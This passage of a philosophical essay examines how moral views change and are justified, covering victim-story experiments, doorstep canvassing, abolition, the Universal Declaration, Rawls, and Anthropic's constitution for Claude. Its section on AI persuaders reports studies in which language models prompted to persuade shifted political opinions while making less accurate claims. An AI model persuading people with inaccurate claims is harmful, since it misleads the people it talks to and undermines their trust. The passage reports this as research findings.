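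Aisha's photograph was modelled on the famous identifiable-victim effect. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments on this effect in 2007. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they gave people five one-dollar bills and a charity's letter, and let them donate anonymously in an envelope. People who read about Rokia, a hungry girl in Mali, gave about twice as much as people who read statistics about millions in need. Adding the statistics to Rokia's story reduced donations. The results seemed to strongly support Rorty's view, and charities noticed them.

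The effect has not held up well. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the Rokia study, which found no effect. That attempt is not decisive, because it used imaginary donations where the original used real money. But Gilad Feldman, a psychologist who took part in it, also points to a 2016 review of 41 results, which found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and giving, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. When he and his colleagues corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the correlation shrank to 0.002. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated another classic experiment with 2,003 people and found no difference between a single identified victim and a single unidentified one, according to FORRT's *The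 "identified victim" effect*.

These failures suggest that giving the victim a name and a face adds little, though they don't show that stories are useless. People may just be insensitive to how many others need help. The townsman might have opened the hall for "a woman from the camp" as readily as for the baker.

### Stories on the doorstep

Better evidence for stories comes from political canvassing. In 2014 the journal *Science* published a study claiming that one conversation with a gay canvasser changed voters' views on same-sex marriage for months, but retracted it in 2015 after two political scientists, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, tried to build on it and, with a colleague, found signs that the data weren't genuine. Broockman and Kalla then tested the method themselves with 501 voters in South Florida, and found that ten-minute conversations reduced prejudice against transgender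 people for at least three months.

Those conversations combined so many techniques that it was hard to say which had worked. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran three further experiments with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters, reported in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (2019). The most informative one concerned immigrants living in the United States without authorisation. Canvassers knocked on doors in Tennessee and California in 2018, shortly before elections in which immigration was a bitter issue. In the full conversation, the canvasser asked for the voter's opinion and listened without criticising it. She then talked about an immigrant she knew and asked the voter about a time someone had shown him compassion when he needed it. She ended by correcting common misconceptions and explaining why she supported immigrants. The shortened version left out the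 stories but kept the corrections and arguments. A third group of voters had a brief chat about something else.

The researchers measured attitudes through a series of online surveys that seemed unrelated to the conversations, so voters had no obvious reason to give answers that would please the canvasser. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. The estimates include people who came to the door or phone but soon ended the conversation.

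| Topic and version | Stories from the people talking | Stories on video | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people, South Florida | Yes | Yes | 0.16 |
| Immigrants, full version | Yes | No | 0.08 |
| Immigrants, shortened version | No | No | 0.02, not distinguishable from zero |
| Transgender people, both kinds of story | Yes | Yes | 0.08 |
| Transgender people, video only | No | Yes | 0.08 |
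| Transgender people, by phone | Yes | No | 0.04 |

An effect of 0.08 is small. In the immigration experiment, voters strongly supported an average of 33% of the pro-immigrant policies after the full conversation and 29% after the unrelated chat. But most attempts to change views on such subjects have no lasting effect, and this difference in attitudes was still detectable about four and a half months later. The views measured were partly moral and partly political, since the surveys covered both prejudice and policies, such as legal status for people who arrived as children.

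This is the best experimental support Rorty has. Arguments alone had no detectable effect on voters' attitudes, but the same arguments had an effect when combined with stories. Kalla and Broockman think people resist persuasion when giving way would threaten their self-image, and that stories and listening without judgment remove the threat. This is close to Rorty's own explanation, which tied sympathy to security and self-respect.

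However, every version that worked also contained arguments, so the experiments don't show what stories do alone. The full version added both stories and patient listening, and it lasted an average of 11 minutes, compared with 5 for the shortened one. The researchers point out, though, that a longer conversation did no better in their second experiment. It is also uncertain whose story matters, because voters who only watched other people's stories on video changed as much as voters who told their own. In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) later separated the techniques and found support for "perspective-getting", which means hearing about the experiences of someone in the disliked group. The second visitor used this technique when he told the townsman about the baker.

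### What AI persuaders add

Researchers can vary a persuader's methods more systematically with large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, than with human canvassers, who differ in charm and stray from their scripts. A model can follow a different instruction in each of thousands of conversations. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used this approach to study how 19 models persuaded 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues in areas such as housing, taxation and immigration. Some of these issues have an obvious moral side, but the results don't separate people's moral views from their views about what a policy would achieve.

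The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling was less effective than supplying information. Models that imitated the doorstep method, or recast the issue in terms of moral values, did worse than models given the plain instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of opinion change. A month after the conversations, 36% to 42% of the original change remained.

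The models' claims were mostly accurate, with 81% passing an automated check that the researchers had compared with the judgments of human fact-checkers. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to persuade with information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Falsehood didn't seem to help, because a model told to invent facts persuaded no more people than one without that instruction, so the errors look more like a by-product of making many claims.

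Facts seem to help human persuaders as well as AI, so machines may not persuade by facts merely because they tell stories badly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint covering 18,978 conversations, compared the two. On ten British policy questions, elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI moved it a further 4.6 points. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Human persuaders were also more effective in the groups that made more claims. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts,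 and those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. This last comparison is weaker evidence than the doorstep experiment because the persuaders chose and described their own methods.

The final experiment in the preprint was closer to a moral task. Participants talked either to an AI or to one of 18 professional fundraisers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised giving by about 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by about 7 pence. The sums were tiny, and the fundraisers had to type, which street and doorstep fundraisers don't usually do. No AI had instructions to tell a story, so the experiment doesn't compare stories with information.

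Most of the changes faded. In September 2026 the researchers questioned people again, typically ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new donation. Doorstep conversations about immigrants changed people less at first but kept most of their effect for about as long. The scales and subjects differ, so these results don't show that stories persuade better. But the method that persuades people most in the first fifteen minutes may not be the one that changes their views permanently.

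Experiments on explicitly moral questions are scarcer. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl asked 767 Americans whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Each participant first read advice from ChatGPT, which had argued for either answer on different occasions. Participants tended to agree with the advice they read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and most said they would have made the same judgment without it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a newer paper by Landes, Francis and Everett, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (2026), to support the claim that AI can change people's moral stance.

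### The campaigns against slavery

The abolition of slavery better fits what Rorty wanted to explain, because whole societies changed their minds and mostly didn't change back. In 1787 a small, mostly Quaker committee in London began a campaign against the British slave trade. Thomas Clarkson rode from port to port collecting shackles, testimony and records of how many sailors died on slave ships. The campaigners printed a plan of one ship, the *Brookes*, showing rows of bodies filling its decks, and in 1789 Olaudah Equiano published an account of his own enslavement. By 1792 about 390,000 people had signed petitions to Parliament, and hundreds of thousands were refusing to eat sugar grown by slaves. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery itself, in most of the empire, in 1833.

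Abolitionist material is hard to divide into arguments and stories. The plan of the slave ship *Brookes* was evidence, based on the measurements of a real ship, and it also horrified people. Clarkson's figures on dead sailors answered the claim that the trade served the national interest by training men for the navy. Historians also disagree about how much persuasion of any kind mattered. In 1944 Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because the sugar colonies were in decline. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the colonies were thriving when Parliament banned the trade, and that abolition therefore went against Britain's economic interest. If Drescher is right, moral opinion has to explain more of the change.

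The most famous sentimental story in the American campaign was Harriet Beecher Stowe's novel *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852), which Rorty listed among the books that show readers what an institution does to people. One episode could almost illustrate his theory. Senator Bird has just voted to punish anyone who helps a runaway slave, and he gives his wife reasons for the law. Then a runaway named Eliza collapses in his kitchen with her small son, and that night he drives them to safety. Stowe comments that until then he had thought of a fugitive as little more than a word in a newspaper.

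Harriet Beecher Stowe's *Uncle Tom's Cabin* sold about 300,000 copies in the United States in its first year and far more in Britain, where over half a million women signed an appeal to American women to oppose slavery. Critics in the South called the novel slander, and in 1857 a Maryland court sentenced Samuel Green, a free black preacher, to ten years in prison after searchers found a copy in his house. Southern and northern writers replied with more than twenty novels, such as *Aunt Phillis's Cabin*, that portrayed kind masters caring for contented slaves. Stowe published a second book documenting cases like those in her story.

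Sales of *Uncle Tom's Cabin* don't show how many people changed their minds. Many buyers already disliked slavery, and Stowe wrote the novel partly in response to the Fugitive Slave Law of 1850, which had already angered the North. In the presidential election eight months after the book came out, the antislavery Free Soil Party won about 5% of the vote, down from 10% in 1848. The party had lost a famous candidate and many of his followers, so this doesn't show that the book failed. But the great shift in northern politics came after 1854, when Congress opened new western territory to slavery. Abraham Lincoln is said to have greeted Stowe as the little woman who had started the war, but historians doubt the story, which first appeared in print decades after his death. The novel probably made many northerners care more about a wrong they already half acknowledged, as Douglass tried to do in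 Rochester, but nobody has managed to measure how many.

### Anderson on contention

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks that argument and sympathy together leave much of British abolition unexplained. In *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress*, a 2014 lecture, she starts from the effects of power. People who profit from a practice and don't have to answer to its victims easily mistake what suits them for what is right. Slaveholders had known the Golden Rule since childhood. They could answer one passage of scripture with another, and could be fond of particular slaves without thinking those slaves should be free.

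Anderson holds that such people need to meet resistance, which she calls contention. People engage in contention when they make claims against others on behalf of someone's interests. They can do this by arguing, but also by petitioning, boycotting, going to court, striking or rebelling. She thinks the claims carry the most weight when the people who suffer under a practice help make them.

The revolt that began in Jamaica at Christmas 1831 fits her account well. Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon, planned a peaceful refusal to work without wages. It grew into a rising of perhaps 60,000 people, and the colonists killed several hundred of them, many by hanging. White mobs then burned the chapels of missionaries they blamed for the revolt. Some of the missionaries sailed to Britain and described what they had seen. More than a million people signed petitions in 1833, and that summer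 Parliament passed the act that ended slavery, with £20 million in compensation for the owners and none for the people they had enslaved.

Such a revolt can give people reasons as well as frighten them. Planters claimed that slaves were contented, or were unfit to live as free workers, and an organised demand for wages was evidence against both claims. The revolt also forced people in London to think about something they had found convenient to ignore. But a minister who votes for abolition only because he fears that the next revolt will do more damage than the last has not changed his moral view. Contention sometimes hardens opinion too. After the enslaved people of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, rose in 1791, opponents of abolition in Britain blamed the campaigners for the bloodshed, and the cause lost support for years.

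Anderson also treats emancipation as what Mill called an experiment in living, in which people try a new practice and find out whether it solves the problem that led them to try it. Planters had predicted massacres, but none followed when the law took effect in 1834. Some abolitionists had predicted that free workers would grow more sugar, but Jamaica's output fell, largely because many people left the plantations to farm for themselves. The experiment had failed by the planters' standard but gone fairly well by the standard of the people who now had their own land, so judging it required choosing whose standard to use.

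In the United States, neither stories nor arguments persuaded enough slaveholders to give up slavery. Hundreds of thousands of enslaved people fled to the Union army during the Civil War, and nearly 180,000 black men fought for the Union. Persuasion still mattered, because many northerners had to become willing to fight slavery, or at least to vote for those who would. But an account of moral change that covers only people who changed their minds leaves out the slaveholders who never did and were defeated in the war.

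### From causes to justification

Rorty was right that arguments alone often fail, but if he thought they rarely achieve anything, he was wrong. The results may be mixed because people can follow an argument fairly calmly when little of their self-respect depends on the answer. Students had unsettled opinions about meat, while many of the Tennessee voters had firm ones about immigrants. If this explanation is right, stories matter most on the subjects where Rorty most wanted change. This is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in setting, length and audience, and nobody has run the same comparison of stories and arguments across a range of moral questions.

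Even if stories clearly did better in such a comparison, that wouldn't show that the people who heard them ended up with better views. The AI experiments make this especially clear. In the 2026 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Whether participants thought a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how often that partner had been wrong. ChatGPT's advice pointed in opposite directions, so it can't have led all the Americans who read it to the right answer.

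Lindauer and colleagues suggest that an argument's power to motivate good behaviour might count in its favour, alongside its validity and the truth of its premises. That power is a reason for a charity to use the pond argument, but it can't be a reason to believe the conclusion, because we would first have to know that giving to distant strangers is good behaviour. The same problem arises with the canvassing experiments. Kalla and Broockman say their method reduced "exclusionary attitudes", and most readers will be glad that it did. But a group that wanted immigrants gone could train its own canvassers to listen without judging and tell true stories about crimes by immigrants, and might well get an equally large effect in the opposite direction.

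Facts about why people hold a moral view can still weaken or strengthen the case for it, as when profit explains why planters defended slavery. Anderson can therefore argue that abolition was more than a change of fashion, since contention removed a known source of error by making the powerful answer to people they had ignored. This is a good argument, but it needs a moral premise. A planter could reply that the enslaved were biased too, in favour of their own freedom, and that Parliament gave in to pressure. To answer him, Anderson has to hold that the interests of the enslaved counted as much as his, which the planter denies.

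## Can values be justified to people who share no foundation?

A Kantian would try to show Anderson's planter that he is contradicting himself, and Rorty would tell the planter about someone he had enslaved. Some philosophers have tried a middle course. Like orators, they start from what people already accept, but they also try to show that the conclusion deserves acceptance.

### Rights without reasons

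The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is the best-known agreement among people with no common foundation. The United Nations adopted it on 10 December 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. While Eleanor Roosevelt's Commission on Human Rights was preparing it, UNESCO, the UN's new agency for education, science and culture, asked thinkers around the world what such rights are based on. Mahatma Gandhi, the composer Arnold Schoenberg and the Chinese philosopher Lo Chung-Shu all replied.

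The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain wrote the introduction to the book that UNESCO made from the replies. He later recalled a meeting at which people with fiercely opposed ideologies had agreed on a draft list of rights. In the Catholic Herald's version, they explained, "we agree on these rights providing we are not asked why." People have since attributed the remark to Maritain himself. Lewis, for example, presents it as Maritain's answer to a question about the Declaration.

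*Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (Taylor, 1996) quotes Maritain as saying he was certain that his way of justifying human rights was the only one with a firm foundation in truth. But he could still agree in practice with people who were equally certain of a different justification. He thought an organisation with practical aims needed its members to share convictions about what to do, but not to share a theory of the world.

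UNESCO's inquiry probably had little effect on the Declaration. The anthropologist Mark Goodale, who searched the archives, reports in a 2018 article for the *UNESCO Courier* that UNESCO sent out between 150 and 170 questionnaires in the spring of 1947 and received about 60 replies. A committee of experts presented its conclusions from them in a report, but in December the Commission voted 8 to 4, with one abstention, not to circulate it to member states or use it in drafting. Goodale says that most Commission members apparently hadn't known about the survey. But in a letter to Roosevelt at the time, UNESCO's representative, Havet (1947), in *Communication Addressed by the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization*, counted about 70 replies and insisted that UNESCO had informed the Commission of its plans at the first session. Maritain's personal influence also seems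 to have been small. Pallares Yabur (2018), in *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares*, calls Maritain's role in the drafting marginal, although Maritain had met some of the most important drafters.

The replies also showed less agreement than people later claimed. The British critic Herbert Read answered that rights and freedoms didn't seem to him to exist on a universal scale. In his introduction to *Letters to the Contrary*, a collection of the replies, Goodale recalls a political theorist telling him in 2005 that the survey had proved human rights universal. Goodale traced this idea to a 2001 book by the legal scholar Mary Ann Glendon, who had relied on UNESCO's volume of 30 replies. He found 22 more in the archives, along with letters from people explaining why they refused to take part. His article *The Myth of Universality* (2018) treats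 the survey's later fame as a sign of how much people want human rights to be universal. Even if the replies had been unanimous, they would have shown only what several dozen invited intellectuals thought.

Maritain's claim doesn't depend on the survey, however. Governments that disagreed about God, property and human nature did vote for the same text.

### What the list leaves open

Elinor Gardner doubts that there was as much agreement on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as Maritain thought. She argues in *Nature and Rights* that the Declaration lists abstract principles, not practical conclusions. People can usually tell whether a doctor is experimenting on patients against their will, but it is much harder to say whether tear gas, sleep deprivation or spanking a child counts as "cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment".

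The rights can also conflict. Article 26 says that education should promote tolerance between nations, races and religions, and that parents have a prior right to choose their children's education. It doesn't settle what to do when parents choose a school that teaches intolerance. Gardner follows MacIntyre in thinking that people can resolve such conflicts only if they agree on what is good for human beings. Otherwise they have what he called a consensus of platitudes.

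Maritain saw part of this problem. According to First Things' *Reflections on the UDHR*, he thought the list of rights needed an ultimate value to harmonise them, or it would be a hodgepodge. He also thought natural law explained why people had agreed at all. On his view, people know its most general precepts by inclination, even if they deny that it exists. *Is Purely Practical Agreement Possible?* draws on this theory to defend him against MacIntyre, Taylor and others. But someone who rejects natural law can attribute the agreement to the war everyone had just lived through, or to the vague wording.

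Gardner is right that agreeing on words doesn't settle hard cases, but people who share a foundation also disagree about them, as Catholics have about war and lending at interest. An incomplete agreement can still settle easy cases. For example, a government can't reasonably say that it needs a theory of human nature before it stops torturing prisoners with electric shocks.

Taylor notices that even the form of the agreement isn't neutral. "I have a right to life" means more than "it is wrong to kill me", because the holder of a right can in principle waive it and help to enforce it. He traces the importance of such rights to European law and philosophy, and reports that critics such as Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's former prime minister, thought this legal culture dissolved communities. Taylor therefore separates the norms people might share from the legal language that expresses them and the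 philosophy that supports them. A society might adopt the norm against torture while changing the legal language and the philosophy.

### Making judgements and principles fit

A person who has no foundation to appeal to can still ask whether her own moral views support one another. She starts from her considered judgements, the ones she makes calmly, knowing the relevant facts and with nothing to gain, and looks for principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, she changes whichever she is less sure of, and continues until they fit. John Rawls called this fit *reflective equilibrium* in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Nelson Goodman had described the justification of logic in much the same way in the 1950s. On his account, people reject an inference if it breaks a rule they won't give up, and change a rule if it permits an inference they won't accept.

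The townsman could do this as follows:

1. He judges that he was right to take in the flooded family, and that the town owes the refugees nothing.
2. The first visitor's principle about blameless people who lose their homes fits the family but conflicts with his judgement about the refugees. So he narrows it to neighbours.
3. He then remembers a pedlar whom he let sleep in his barn during a blizzard. The pedlar was nobody's neighbour, but the townsman is certain that it would have been wicked to leave him outside.
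4. He tries another principle, that people should shelter anyone in danger nearby if they can do so at little cost. This fits the family and the pedlar. It also covers the refugees, at least while the hall is empty, so he gives up his judgement that the town owes them nothing.
5. He still thinks that nobody has to give up his own bed to a stranger. The new principle allows this, because that cost isn't small.

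He has changed both a principle and a judgement, and nobody had to prove to him that reason requires hospitality.

But at the third step he might instead have decided that sheltering the pedlar was kind, though not a duty. Then the principle about neighbours would fit all his judgements, and the hall would stay shut. This is why critics say the method only tidies up prejudices. Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that making a set of beliefs coherent doesn't make them credible if they weren't credible to begin with.

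The usual reply is that this is only *narrow* reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her present judgements and the principles closest to them. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, she also considers rival principles, the best arguments for each, and relevant findings from psychology, history and economics. Norman Daniels, who worked out the idea in 1979, added that this background must support a principle independently of the judgements the principle was meant to explain. Otherwise she would be counting the same judgements twice.

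This makes it much harder for a townsman to defend limiting his duties to neighbours. He has to ask why living inside the town should matter so much. If he says that neighbours repay help, he must explain why he helped a family from the lower street who could never repay him. If he learns that people competing with outsiders for land readily invent faults in them, he has reason to distrust his own low opinion of the refugees. He also has to hear the case for opening the hall from people who believe it.

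Wide equilibrium therefore has a fair chance of exposing prejudices, but isn't certain to. Someone brought up to despise outsiders may find the psychology unconvincing and the refugees' arguments impudent. Two careful people may also reach different equilibria, and Rawls left open whether everyone would reach the same one. Brandt's objection stands to that extent. But every other method also relies on unproved judgements, such as whether Gewirth's fifth step follows. A person who has tested her view against the strongest alternatives she can find has better grounds for it than one who hasn't.

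### A consensus and a truce

Rawls thought that free people who reason well will go on disagreeing about religion and philosophy. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he asked how they could still live under principles that each of them accepts as just. His answer was an *overlapping consensus*, in which they all support the same political principles, each for their own reasons. Taylor regards Maritain's practical agreement as an earlier statement of the idea and hopes for a worldwide version, although Rawls was writing about the citizens of a single democracy.

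Suppose the town has two chapels, the Old and the New, whose members think each other damned. After years of fighting that neither can win, they sign a promise to leave each other alone. Then the New Chapel doubles its membership, and its elders lock the Old Chapel's doors. Rawls called this kind of truce a *modus vivendi*. His example was sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants, who both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. They tolerated each other only while they lacked the strength to do otherwise.

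Suppose the New Chapel's members believe that forced worship is worthless to God, while the Old Chapel's members believe that conscience is a gift no council may take away. Each side then has a moral reason to leave the other in peace, and would still do so if it doubled in size. An observer couldn't distinguish this town from the other in quiet years. He would have to see what happened when one side became more powerful, or listen to what its preachers told their own people about the promise.

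Rawls thought that a truce could turn into a consensus. People who at first put up with toleration may come to value it and interpret their faith accordingly, as many churches in Europe and America eventually did. An agreement that people first accepted out of exhaustion can therefore become sincere, though this doesn't show that toleration is right.

### Reasons citizens owe each other

*Public reason* is Rawls's standard for how citizens should justify laws to one another. He thought that when citizens decide constitutional questions or matters of basic justice, they should be able to support their position with reasons that others could reasonably be expected to accept as free and equal citizens. An elder who votes to close the Old Chapel because scripture condemns it is using the council's power on grounds that others can't be expected to share. He could argue instead that the roof is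 about to collapse, but only if he would make the same argument about his own chapel in the same condition.

The philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff objected that this rule is unfair to believers who think they ought to base their decisions about justice on their faith. Rawls had already relaxed it, and by 1997 he allowed people to offer religious reasons at any time, provided that they also gave suitable public reasons in due course. He didn't want to condemn the abolitionists or Martin Luther King, whose religious arguments supported equal freedom for everyone. This change answers much of the complaint, but a believer whose position has no public argument behind it still has to accept that she may not impose it by law.

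Rawls's public reason resembles Habermas's demand that norms be acceptable to everyone they affect. But Rawls based it on a moral idea about how citizens should treat each other when they make laws they must all obey, and didn't try to derive it from the assumptions people make when they argue.

### Does agreement justify anything?

In a 1995 exchange, Habermas asked Rawls whether the overlapping consensus helps to show that his principles are right or only that a society built on them would last. Rawls answered by distinguishing three kinds of justification. A philosopher can argue for the principles from political values alone, such as fairness and equal liberty. Each citizen can then decide whether the principles fit with everything else she believes. The public justifies them when reasonable citizens have all accepted them in this way and know that the others have too.

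Most of the justification for a value therefore comes before people discover that they agree on it. Agreement can add some support if people reached it independently. If a Confucian scholar, a Catholic and an atheist each condemn torture, the condemnation is less likely to be a peculiarity of one creed. But for centuries most of the world's religions and many philosophers agreed, each for their own reasons, that wives should obey their husbands, and this wide, stable agreement didn't justify the rule.

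People can agree on a list of values on the condition that nobody asks why. Each may have a good justification of their own, but the list secures only agreement, as a truce does. Reflective equilibrium can justify a value to the person who reaches it, and wide equilibrium does so better than narrow, but it doesn't show that someone with different starting points must accept the same value. An overlapping consensus combines many such justifications and adds the assurance that others will keep to the terms. Public reason, if it succeeds, justifies making people obey a law, but it leaves open whether the law reflects the truth about how to live.

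### Rorty's Rawls

Rorty thought this was all the justification a liberal society could use. He had first read *A Theory of Justice* as an attempt to ground liberalism in a theory of human nature. In "The Priority of Democracy to Philosophy" (1988), he decided Rawls was only organizing the principles and intuitions typical of liberals. He began with Thomas Jefferson's remark that a neighbour who believed in twenty gods or none did him no injury. Rorty thought Rawls had made philosophical questions about the self and the moral order a private matter, as Jefferson had done with theology. Citizens may pursue such questions, but their institutions don't depend on the answers. A philosopher may *articulate* liberal democracy, but it doesn't need him to *back it up*. If a theory of the self conflicted with liberal democracy, Rorty would keep the democracy and look for another theory.

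Keeping an institution without first settling the theory behind it is sensible when people are surer of the institution than of any theory. Most people are more certain that the police shouldn't torture suspects than of any account of human nature, so it would be odd to suspend the ban until philosophers had agreed. Reflective equilibrium supports the same conclusion. But people can also be very sure of unjust institutions, as Jefferson was of those under which he held slaves. Wide equilibrium requires people to listen to theories that might show their institutions to be unjust, while Rorty comes close to deciding in advance that no theory could.

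Rorty also read Rawls as closer to his own view than Rawls's texts support. Rawls didn't deny that there is an independent moral order. He wanted a political agreement that people could join whether or not they believed in one, so he couldn't base it on antifoundationalism, which many citizens reject. He also regarded the idea of citizens as free and equal as a moral idea, not just a local habit. Rorty could accept that description and say that the habit is what makes the idea moral for us. They would then differ over what to say to someone who doesn't have the habit. In the essay, Rorty gives Nietzsche and Ignatius Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, as examples of people whom liberals would have to regard as mad. He means only that people with a liberal upbringing can't take them seriously as fellow citizens, not that they misunderstood human nature.

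### Who has to agree

Rawls also left some people out, because he sought agreement only among "reasonable" citizens, who want fair terms of cooperation and accept that others may disagree with them in good faith. He wrote that a society has to keep doctrines that reject democratic freedoms in check, as it does war and disease. It may well have to, but the decision to count only reasonable people can't be justified by those people's agreement. A sect could just as easily declare that only its own members' agreement matters, and it would then have the agreement of everyone it counts. David Estlund argued in 1998 that political liberalism must therefore claim that at least one thing is true, and not merely acceptable to reasonable people, namely that they are the people to whom it owes a justification.

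The refugees are a harder case, because they may be as reasonable as anyone in town. Rawls simplified his theory by imagining a closed society that people enter by birth and leave by death. There, both chapels could sincerely agree, each for its own religious reasons, that the hall belongs to the townspeople, and keep to that rule whichever chapel was stronger. That would be an overlapping consensus among the townspeople, but the refugees would still be without shelter, and the agreement would not settle whether anyone should have consulted them.

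Someone who thinks the town should have asked the people left out of its consensus has to argue that their interests count, and can't do so by pointing to that consensus. The townsman can reach this conclusion from his own certainty about the pedlar, without a universal foundation. But this is still a moral argument, and it is needed even if we follow Rorty's advice to do without philosophical backing, and even if a story persuades people faster.

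The Universal Declaration of Human Rights raises the same question. An early draft began by saying that "all men" are born free and equal. Hansa Mehta, the Indian delegate, got the Commission on Human Rights to change this to "all human beings" because she feared that governments would use the older phrase to exclude women. When the Declaration was adopted in 1948, much of Africa and Asia had no vote because it was under colonial rule, in some cases by states that voted for the Declaration. Article 2 extended the same rights to people in territories that didn't govern themselves, though most of them had never had a chance to agree to it.

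## How do AI developers justify the values they write for their systems?

People all over the world now use AI systems, but most of them have had no say in the values that companies write for these systems, just as many people covered by the Universal Declaration had no say in what it said. Two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have published long accounts of the values they chose and their reasons for them. Anthropic addresses its reasons mainly to its own model, Claude, while OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, addresses human readers.

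### How written values get into a model

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word of a text, adjusting billions of numbers in the model, called weights, until it predicts well across a very large body of human writing. The resulting model can continue a scam letter as readily as a sermon, so developers then train it further to behave the way they want.

Developers can introduce the values they specify during training. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses its constitution to rank responses and to produce synthetic data, which is training text written by a model. For example, if a user asks for help with a cruel letter, one model can write several replies and a second can judge which best fits the constitution. Training then adjusts the first model's weights to make similar replies more likely. The values end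 up in the weights, so the model can act on them without being given the document. The method is imprecise, and Anthropic warns in its announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the constitution.

### A document that explains itself

Anthropic published its first constitution for Claude in May 2023. It contained instructions meant to prevent harmful or unhelpful output, but Claude struggled to apply them to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). The replacement, *Claude’s Constitution*, came out in January 2026 and consists mostly of explanation. It asks four things of Claude, in order of priority: not undermining human oversight of AI, being ethical, following Anthropic's more specific guidelines, and being helpful. Anthropic explains even the rules it never wants Claude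 to break, because it wants Claude to "understand and ideally agree with the reasoning behind them".

Anthropic explains the values it writes for Claude partly because it considers Claude capable enough to use its judgement, as an experienced professional does. Another reason is that rules imposed without explanation tend to generalise badly. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help when people discuss their emotions, even when this didn't help them, it might draw the broader conclusion that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Anthropic also thinks that values one has examined and endorsed are more robust than imposed values, which may crack under pressure.

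Anthropic hopes that Claude will reach a kind of reflective equilibrium, in which it endorses its core values after careful reflection. In Rawls's account, a reasoner tests a principle against judgements she already holds, whereas Claude gets many of its judgements from training on the same document that contains the principles. Its earlier training on human writing supplies some independent material, including many objections to companies like Anthropic. But because one company chooses so much of the training material, it is hard to heed Daniels's warning against counting the same judgements twice.

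### If there is a true ethics

Anthropic had to explain what it meant by "ethical" without waiting for philosophers to agree. Its answer is conditional:

1. If there is a "true, universal ethics" that binds all rational agents, whatever their psychology or culture, Claude should be good by that standard.
2. If there isn't, but humanity's moral traditions would arrive at a privileged "basin of consensus" by growing in ways that people endorsed, Claude should be good by that.
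3. If there is neither, Claude should be good by the ideals in the document, chiefly honesty, harmlessness and care for everyone with a stake, as people committed to those ideals would refine them on reflection.

Kant and Gewirth tried to prove that the first condition holds, and many realists believe it does. The second resembles Habermas's idea of agreement under ideal conditions, and the third is close to Rorty's view.

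Anthropic doesn't claim to know which condition holds, so the passage doesn't justify any particular value. It is more like the agreement Maritain described, because people with different theories of ethics can all accept it. Sibarium's *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (2026) profiled the people who shape Claude's values. Someone who agrees with the remark in that title can accept the passage because they expect the first condition to fail, while a Catholic can accept it because they expect that condition to hold.

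The second and third conditions raise a familiar problem, because somebody has to decide which developments of a tradition count as growth. A tradition in which wives must obey their husbands might endorse only changes that keep the rule, and an outsider would need her own standard to call this stagnation. The third condition leaves the refining to people who already accept the document's ideals, which amounts to relying on Rorty's competent audience.

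Another objection is that the order of the conditions reflects a particular culture. Anthropic ranks a universal ethics above any "culturally contingent ideal", and Rorty would have called this a habit of the European Enlightenment. An observant Jew may keep the Sabbath because it belongs to his people's covenant, and think it no less important for not binding everyone. Anthropic concedes that its intention is "not fully neutral" between philosophical positions. Where neutrality isn't possible, it aims for value judgements that a wide range of the people concerned can be reasonably comfortable with.

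The objection seems weaker against the first condition than against the third. Catholics, Muslims and Stoics have all claimed to know truths that bind everyone, so universalism isn't peculiar to the modern West. If such truths exist, it can't be parochial to prefer them. The document's ideals are easier to trace to a particular culture. Anthropic holds Claude to a standard of honesty that rules out even white lies, such as telling someone you love a gift that you dislike. In many societies that lie is ordinary courtesy, and refusing to tell it is rude. Anthropic does give a reason that doesn't depend on culture. People need to be able to trust what increasingly capable AI systems tell them, though this is a stronger reason for honesty about medical advice than about gifts.

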